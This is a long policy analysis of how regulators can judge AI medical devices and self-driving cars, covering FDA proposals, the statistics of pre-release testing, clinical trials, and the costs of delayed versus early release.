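The FDA has been more reluctant to make this trade for devices. Lenz notes that earlier guidance allowed data gathered after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has seldom wanted to rely on such data.

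The trade makes most sense where mistakes are fairly common, easy for a reviewer to recognise, and correctable before they do lasting damage. It makes little sense for the stroke system, where a single mistake can kill. Devices at the bottom left of the grid need little evidence anyway, so the argument is mainly about those in the middle, such as a chatbot that gives advice on long-term illnesses.

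The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice. The pilot at least limits the number of products, and its results could show whether makers do the monitoring they promise.

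### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and device companies all took part.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the grid to have less influence. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide what evidence a maker should collect, but not as a "de facto new classification system" that decides which route a device must take. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently on the grid. It also fears that sharp boundaries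 would lead companies to design products around them instead of around the risks.

The Chamber opposes treating software for patients as riskier simply because patients use it. It would instead judge the risk by what happens between the software's output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person checks the output. That is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment, but less reassuring for one that advises on tonight's insulin dose, because the patient may be the only person checking.

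The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Much of this is a dispute about wording, since the FDA's ten elements already include both tasks. The more substantive disagreement is that some of the research the FDA cites proposes regulating generative AI through something like a medical licence, while the Chamber wants approval to stay tied to a stated use.

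Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale and leaves the monitoring to clinics, nobody may do it properly, because a small clinic can't easily tell whether a model has got worse.

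Outside the formal comments, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that current standards are "still looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should keep their products working well but says they don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, even those not marketed for health. The discussion paper would not provide that oversight because it covers only products that legally count as medical devices.

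### Does the FDA have the power?

The FDA deliberately left open whether it could do all this under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the monitoring proposals may need new powers. This is awkward because the FDA would be giving up evidence it can clearly demand before sale in return for evidence from monitoring that it may lack the power to require.

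The FDA's power to require monitoring depends on the route a device takes to market. With premarket approval, the FDA can require further studies as a condition of approval. After a 510(k) clearance, it can order surveillance only in certain cases, for example if a failure would probably have serious health consequences. De Novo review may be the easiest route, because the rules the FDA writes for a new type of device can include monitoring and also bind later devices of that type. Even then, the law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective before the FDA authorises it, so later monitoring can add to that assurance but can't replace it.

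*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in an earlier round of comments, the device makers' association AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. Congress has since told the FDA to report on any changes in the law it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until Congress acts, the safest course for the FDA is to reduce its demands before sale only where it can already enforce the monitoring.

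### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain has tried supervised testing before changing its rules. In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, where developers can test products in simulations or real clinical settings, working with the regulator, the health service and the bodies that certify devices. Developers who take part still have to go through the normal approval process before selling their products.

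The MHRA chose five products for a pilot in December 2024. They included a Philips system that uses a language model to summarise radiology reports, software from Lenus Health that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse, and an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. A fourth, from Newton's Tree, monitors how other AI systems perform in hospitals. The regulator used each product to work on a different problem, such as how to detect invented answers or how much explanation a clinician needs.

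The pilot ended in spring 2025 and mainly produced lessons about how to test and monitor such products. With so few products and no comparison group, it could not show whether supervised testing makes devices safer or gets them to patients sooner. The MHRA thought it useful enough to continue and chose seven products for a second round later that year, with £1 million of government funding. The MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules, based partly on lessons from the Airlock.

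The Airlock is slower than the trade the FDA is considering, and it takes only a handful of products a year, while American regulators authorise hundreds of AI devices. But a regulator could combine the two by using supervised tests to find out which kinds of monitoring catch mistakes, and only then accepting that monitoring in place of some of the evidence it now requires before sale.

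## Can testing before release show that a system is safe enough?

A test can show that a system is safe enough only if someone has defined "enough", and regulators use several standards. Aviation authorities set a maximum failure rate. The UN's driving rules compare the system with a competent and careful human driver. Makers who use the American 510(k) route compare a medical device with one already on sale, and developers of diagnostic AI often compare their systems with doctors.

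The same system can pass one of these standards and fail another. Take a hypothetical robotaxi that kills 0.8 people per 100 million miles:

| Standard | Limit, in deaths per 100 million miles | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average American driver in 2013 | 1.09 | Yes |
| A careful driver, estimated by leaving out crashes that involve alcohol | about 0.64 | No |
| An older robotaxi that also kills 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
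| Aviation's one failure in a billion hours, at 25 miles per hour | 0.004 | No |

The figure for the careful driver is crude, because alcohol is involved in about 41% of fatal crashes but does not cause all of them. The aviation limit is strict partly because one failure can kill hundreds of people. A regulator who applied that limit to cars would reject a robotaxi that kills about a quarter fewer people than human drivers. Regulators cannot use test results to determine which row is the right one.

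### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

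When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than once in 100 trials.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used this kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety* to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

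That is the most favourable case. A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and a regulator may want to know that the cars are better than human drivers, not just no worse. The table gives their results at 95% confidence, with the time for the same hundred cars:

| Event counted | To show the cars are no worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | To find the true rate, to within 20% | To show the cars are 20% better than human drivers |
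|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The distances in the last column are also long enough to reduce the risk of holding back a good car. A car that really is 20% better would pass the test four times out of five. For deaths, that takes 11 billion miles, and with only 5 billion the car would pass half the time. If its death rate were 5% lower instead of 20%, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

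The required mileage also depends on how much confidence the regulator demands. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. But a regulator who accepted 50% would have about an even chance of approving a car that fell just short of the safety target.

Some engineers think that assuming a fleet of a hundred cars makes the problem look worse than it is. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be a release, even if their owner called it a test.

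It takes fewer miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers if it is much safer. If it kills a fifth as often, about 580 million miles would usually be enough, because human drivers would have killed about six people over that distance and the car probably no more than two. Waymo has driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have killed 2.4 people over that distance, so a car exactly as deadly as they are would still have about a 9% chance of killing nobody. Deaths alone therefore can't yet show with much confidence that a car is safer. Injuries can, since human drivers would have injured about 170 people over the same distance. But Waymo gathered much of this evidence after release, by running a taxi service.

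Testing before release can't practically show that a system meets aviation's limit of less than one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years, so aviation authorities examine how developers built the software instead of waiting for failures.

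### Test miles and real miles

All these figures are valid only if the software stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, testers must restart the count after every update that could affect safety. The figures also depend on failures being independent, which is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same program. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled all over the city. Counting each car as a separate trial would have missed the risk of them all failing together.

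The most important assumption is that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Suppose a car has a fatal failure once per million miles on rainy nights and once per 100 million miles otherwise. If rainy nights make up 1% of the test miles, the car will appear to fail about twice per 100 million miles. If customers then do 10% of their driving on rainy nights, it will fail about 11 times per 100 million miles. Another billion test miles with the same mix of weather would make the tester more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

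An operational design domain is supposed to prevent this by stating the conditions in advance. But Christensen and colleagues note that such domains are necessarily approximations of the real world. Engineers can list the weather, speeds and kinds of road, and still not know how often customers will encounter each combination.

The human side of the comparison has the same weakness. The rate of 1.09 covers every vehicle and road in the country, including motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. A robotaxi that stays on city streets in good weather should be compared with people driving ordinary cars on the same streets in similar weather. The benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and safer vehicles account for much of the fall since then.

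### Scenarios and simulation

Engineers can stage rare events on a test track, such as a child running into the road. If a child runs into the road once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child one time in 1,000, the car will hit a child once per 100 million miles. A tester would need to drive 300 million miles on the road without hitting a child to rule out a higher rate, but would need only 3,000 track runs without hitting a dummy. This reduction in testing is the best reason to test chosen scenarios.

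Levy and Perl propose a way to combine such tests into one figure. For each hazard *i*, the tester estimates how often the system meets it, *wᵢ*, and how likely the system is to fail when it does, *Pᵢ*. The total risk is then roughly

*w*₁ × *P*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ + … + *wₖ* × *Pₖ*.

In one example, the camera in an emergency braking system faces glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. A regulator can give each hazard a share of the permitted risk, so the developer knows which failures to work on.

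The frequencies are hard to estimate, though. Near a school, children may run into the road five times as often, which makes that part of the risk five times as large. The estimate also omits the risk from any hazard missing from the list. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 ran software whose designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. People who overlook a situation when they write the software can easily overlook it again when they write the tests.

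Simulation makes it easy to run each scenario thousands of times with small changes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Waymo's engineers (Scanlon et al., 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash in the role of the driver who had started it, and 82% in the role of the other driver.

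This is good evidence that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes. But records of human crashes don't include crashes that only a machine would cause. A sober human driver is unlikely to mistake a row of traffic cones for an open lane, so a simulator built from human crashes would give an engineer little reason to test for that mistake.

The simulator needs testing too, and the rule of three also applies there. If engineers run 3,000 braking scenarios both on a track and in the simulator, and the results agree every time, they can be 95% confident that the simulator gives the wrong result in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. Running a billion more scenarios in the simulator alone does not improve this figure. Simulated brakes are fairly easy to check because the physics is well understood. Simulated pedestrians are much harder, and so are simulated camera images, because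 a neural network may react to details of an image that no engineer thought to reproduce.

### Proofs, monitors and certificates

A mathematical proof can cover every input without sampling. Researchers have used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten safety properties of early neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The networks had about 300 artificial neurons each, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several tools that found none was both complete and able to handle large networks.

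Their own design, which uses a backup table to correct a network's mistakes, shows another limit. They checked its advice at every point on a grid of possible encounters, but real aircraft encounters can fall between those points. An earlier team had proved its own network correct across whole regions, including the space between points, but only at fixed speeds and for a single moment in the encounter.

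Even with better tools, someone has to write down what the network should do, and there is no formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

Another option is a runtime monitor. Levy and Perl propose one that takes over if conditions leave the certified range, for example in extreme weather, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Christensen and colleagues suggest detecting this by comparing current conditions with recorded ones. Requiring a close match will often stop the car when it could have safely gone on, while accepting a loose one will let it drive on in conditions that nobody has tested.

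A monitor makes testing easier because the main system no longer has to be nearly perfect. Testers must still show that the monitor detects problems in time and that stopping is safe, since stopping can create a new hazard, for example when a car stops on a tram line.

The most ambitious substitute is the statistical certificate that Levy and Perl propose. They use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many random samples the developer must test. For a limit *δ* and a permitted chance of error *α*, the number is

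*n* = ln(1 / *α*) / (2 × *δ*²).

For aviation's limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, this comes to about 2.3 billion billion samples. A computer testing a million images a second would need 73,000 years.

Hoeffding's formula, however, requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare. Under the reasoning behind the rule of three, 4.6 billion samples without a failure are enough for the same limit and confidence, and the same computer could test them in 77 minutes. Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than the samples themselves, which are only slightly altered copies of familiar images.

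The underlying method also tries to use fewer samples. For each altered image, it records how confident the network was in its best wrong answer, fits a bell curve to those scores, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data, so a test confirming that the curve fits the middle may provide no useful evidence about the tail. Levy and Perl themselves warn that random sampling can miss a narrow pocket of failures and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

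The braking example also borrows aviation's limit, which is per hour, while the test produces a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and the example gives no method for converting a probability per image into one per hour. The example is an illustration, and nobody has yet used the method to certify a real braking system.

Their proposal is still useful because the regulator has to announce the number before anyone runs the test. The developer then can't choose a standard that its product happens to meet, and an outsider can repeat the test and get a pass or a fail.

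### Epic's sepsis alert

Medical software usually fails much more often than aircraft, which makes its failures easier to measure. But tests can still be misleading if they don't resemble how doctors will use the product.

Epic, an American company, supplies hospitals with records software that included a program for scoring each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the program. In Epic's own tests, it had an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

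*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the program separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the threshold studied, the program raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. About seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

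Epic objected that each hospital should adjust the threshold to suit its staff. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, but the area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later study at the same university, suggests part of the explanation. Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores that the program gave before doctors began to suspect sepsis, and those scores predicted sepsis about as well as chance. The program's inputs included some of the doctors' orders for the patient, so it may have been detecting their suspicions instead of the disease. A test that also counts later scores can make such a program look accurate, even though doctors who already suspect sepsis no longer need the warning. Epic had reworked the program in 2022, so these results apply to the earlier version.

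### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence comes from using the system in the real care of randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system sorted the mammograms by risk, sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the others to one, and marked suspicious areas for them.

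*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

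| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more, a margin the researchers set in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI passed. With a margin of 15%, the AI would have failed on the same data. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the 12% fall nonsignificant.

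Other results strengthen the case. The panel reports that in the AI group, screening detected 29% more cancers and radiologists had 44% less reading work. Gommers and colleagues also found 38 large interval cancers with AI and 48 without it. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence, even if it only matches the old method.

The size of the trial shows how much evidence it takes to measure even a fairly common failure. It enrolled more than 100,000 women, and the main result rests on about 175 interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, even the difference in detection was not quite significant. The final results came nearly five years after the first woman joined. The software was already on sale in Europe when the trial began, so regulators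 had not waited for this evidence.

The result also comes from radiologists working with one system in one Swedish screening programme. It would not support letting the AI read mammograms alone. Because the trial counted cancers, not deaths, it doesn't show how many lives the system saves.

### Simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. It starts with few details about a patient, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and commits to a diagnosis when it has enough information.

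Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an AI system was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On emergency department records, which are more typical of everyday medicine, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Simulated cases are good for a comparison like this because the doctors and the software face the same patients, a wrong answer hurts nobody, and another team can repeat the test. The gap is far too large to be luck, so the system can reason from symptoms and test results to a diagnosis much better than those doctors could under the same conditions.

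The choice of doctors for comparison matters, though, as the choice of standard did for the robotaxi. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, repeats a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The study included neither. The system has therefore beaten generalists working alone, which may be the right comparison for a rural clinic but not for a teaching hospital.

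The journal's cases are also unusual because they were chosen for having a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas most people who see a doctor with a headache have nothing serious. A system that looks for rare diseases will do well on such cases, but in an ordinary clinic it might send healthy people for scans and biopsies. The emergency records reduce this problem, but they describe patients whom somebody else had already questioned and examined. In a live consultation, a patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or refuse a test.

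Accuracy also differs from safety. The 17% of cases the system got wrong might include harmless near misses or mistakes that would have killed the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The test could also have missed rare errors altogether. It used 304 cases from the journal, and a system that makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 500 would have a better than even chance of making none in that many cases.

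Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To show with 95% confidence that the system makes a fatal mistake with fewer than one patient in 1,000, the hospital would need to study it with about 3,000 patients and see no fatal mistakes.

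## What delay costs and what early release costs

While a hospital studies a new diagnostic system with 3,000 patients, everyone else is still diagnosed with existing methods, and some are misdiagnosed. If the new system is better, waiting leads to some misdiagnoses that it would have prevented.

### Four policies for one uncertain system

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that some hazard kills 1,000 people a year. Regulators think a new AI system has an 80% chance of saving 200 of them each year and a 20% chance of causing 500 extra deaths. On average, a year of full use therefore saves

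(0.8 × 200) − (0.2 × 500) = 60 lives.

Over two years, releasing the system everywhere without monitoring saves 120 lives. If regulators instead spend the first year on a perfect test, they save nobody that year and 0.8 × 200 = 160 lives in the second, when they release the system only if it is good. A pilot covering 5% of use saves three lives in the first year and, if it reveals whether the system is good, 160 in the second. Full release with reliable monitoring saves the most lives, with 60 in the first year and 160 in the second, because regulators withdraw the system after the first year if it is harmful.

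The order changes if monitoring fails or if nobody can reverse the release:

| Policy | Lives saved if everything works | If monitoring fails | If release is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, no monitoring | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| A year's wait for a perfect test | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Pilot on 5% of use, then a decision | 163 | 63 | 158 |
| Full release with monitoring | 220 | 120 | 120 |

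When monitoring fails, the pilot becomes the worst choice because regulators give up most of the first year's benefit, learn nothing, and release the system anyway. When release is irreversible, regulators learn that a system is harmful but can't withdraw it from its first users. The pilot is then slightly worse than waiting, because a harmful system kills 25 more people in the second year.

If monitoring catches a harmful system with probability *d*, a monitored release saves 120 + 100*d* lives on average, which is more than waiting saves if *d* is above 40%. The longer the period, the more it matters whether a harmful system can be withdrawn. After ten years, a one-year wait has saved 1,440 lives on average, a monitored release 1,500, and an irreversible release 600.

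There is a 20% chance that the monitored release kills 500 people before anyone withdraws the system, while the pilot kills 25. A regulator could reasonably choose the pilot to avoid that larger loss, even though it saves 57 fewer lives on average. The ranking also depends on the 20% figure. If the chance of harm were above two in seven, or about 29%, the first year of full release would on average kill more people than it saved, and waiting would be better than even a well-monitored release.

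### Releasing cars that are only slightly safer

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND published the best-known attempt to quantify the harm of waiting, *The Enemy of Good*, in 2017. They compared releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how people adopted them and how they improved.

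Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

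The larger figure depends heavily on how much the cars improve after release. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If cars that were 10% safer had replaced every other vehicle overnight and then never improved, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. To save several hundred thousand, the cars have to keep getting safer. The model assumes that they do, and that earlier release makes them improve sooner. AZPM's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (2017) says the technology "improves with experience".

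That is plausible, but a company may not need millions of cars to get the experience. If it can learn nearly as much from a few thousand cars and a good simulator, wide release does little to speed up improvement, and the argument for early release is much weaker.

A regulator also couldn't carry out the policy as stated, because confirming a 10% difference in death rates would take far more than the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% difference. The regulator would instead be releasing cars it believed to be 10% safer, and some would be more dangerous than the drivers they replaced. The invented example above is closer to that situation than the RAND model is.

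Extra driving can also cancel out a small safety advantage. Total mileage rises if people travel more because they no longer have to drive, or if empty robotaxis cruise between passengers. A car that is 10% safer per mile loses its whole benefit once it drives 11% more miles than it replaces, while one that is 82% safer would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced.

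If self-driving cars that are barely safer than human drivers cause a string of notorious crashes, a public backlash could delay the much safer cars that were supposed to follow. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger note in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that two such crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

Kalra and Groves argue convincingly against waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect. Their case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than the average human driver is much weaker, because it depends on the cars improving quickly, the regulator being able to measure such a small difference, and the public accepting the early deaths.

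### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo's record gives a much better idea of the harm delay would do, though only for one company's cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. It was led by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

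Waymo has kept updating the comparison with the same methods. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The bottom row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. If these figures are right, leaving another 100 million miles to human drivers would mean roughly 310 more crashes with injuries, about 20 of them serious.

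But these numbers can't show whether Kalra and Groves were right about the 10% threshold. An earlier study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the cars were apparently past the 75% threshold almost from the start. However, nobody could have measured this without letting them drive.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting crashes per mile doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, because the result still depends on the benchmark, the place and the driving conditions. To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction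 in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful one. This is the right comparison for estimating the harm caused by delay, since robotaxis would replace average drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re set a slightly stricter benchmark by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, and 92% fewer when the comparison included older cars.

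Teoh and colleagues did an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Most crashes were too minor. Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

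The results varied by city. Compared with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The San Francisco result also depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo estimates that people driving in the same parts of the city as its cars have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues got about 1.3, using the whole urban area, including Oakland, and making no correction for unreported crashes. The years also differ, so the comparison is rough, but Waymo's figure for its own cars there is 0.67, which is 90% below the first number and about half the second.

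A robotaxi has no driver to injure, and in nearly half of the 64 crashes the car had no passengers either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars from several companies hurt someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car was occupied, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off are 95% less frequent than the human benchmark.

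Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. The cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although critics sometimes suspect that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking abruptly. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

**Deaths.** The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving any driverless car. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. But at that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in only about one fatal crash over their 50 million miles. Waymo has driven much further since, but it doesn't publish deaths separately because it says the distance is still too short for a statistically significant result.

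Neither comparison includes freeways, so neither addresses the DMV's concern about construction zones there. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so its crash rates would not include a patient who died because a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance. Because Waymo is the only company to publish enough mileage for such a study, nobody outside Cruise can say how Cruise's cars compared with human drivers before it stopped running them. A regulator who relied on Waymo's record alone would be judging early release only by the company that succeeded.

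In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems fair. The evidence is now strong enough that keeping Waymo's cars off the city streets where they already operate would probably lead to more deaths and would certainly lead to more injuries. It justifies much less confidence about freeways, snow, or another company's software.

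### Devices that reached Europe first

Medical devices have a longer history, and governments have sometimes treated similar products differently. For years, European rules let makers sell many high-risk devices with less clinical evidence than the FDA required. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) examined 27 newly approved heart and blood-vessel devices and found that Europe was three to seven years ahead of the United States in approving them.

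Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of those that Europe approved first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that the United States approved first. After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in Europe.

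This finding is a reason for caution about early release, but it doesn't measure how much harm early release causes. Nobody assigned devices to Europe or America at random, and companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe because approval was easier. According to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*, only 206 of the 309 devices had approval in both markets. The other 103 count as European-first, and some of them may be devices that American review would have kept out. An alert may also concern anything from a loose label to a fatal defect. Most importantly, the study didn't count the patients who benefited from getting a good device years earlier.

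There may have been fewer of those patients than the head start suggests. A researcher on the study told TCTMD, a news site for heart specialists, that European doctors seemed to be "understandably and justifiably waiting" for American trial results before recommending a device. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* cites this as a reason to doubt that the European approach was even good for business. If doctors wait for the trial anyway, early approval saves fewer lives than its supporters expect, but it also does less harm.

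### The price of being first

Ariel Dora Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, studied how delay affects medical device makers. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first high-risk device of each kind to reach the FDA with later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports her estimate that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of an average $94 million to bring such a device to market. Smaller companies made 14% of the later devices but only 7% of the first ones.

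Stern found that the novelty of a technology, which gives the FDA more to learn, explained little of the delay in approving it. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), describing an earlier version of her paper, says the problem was unfamiliar procedure, because nobody had settled what the application should contain. Approval went faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device.

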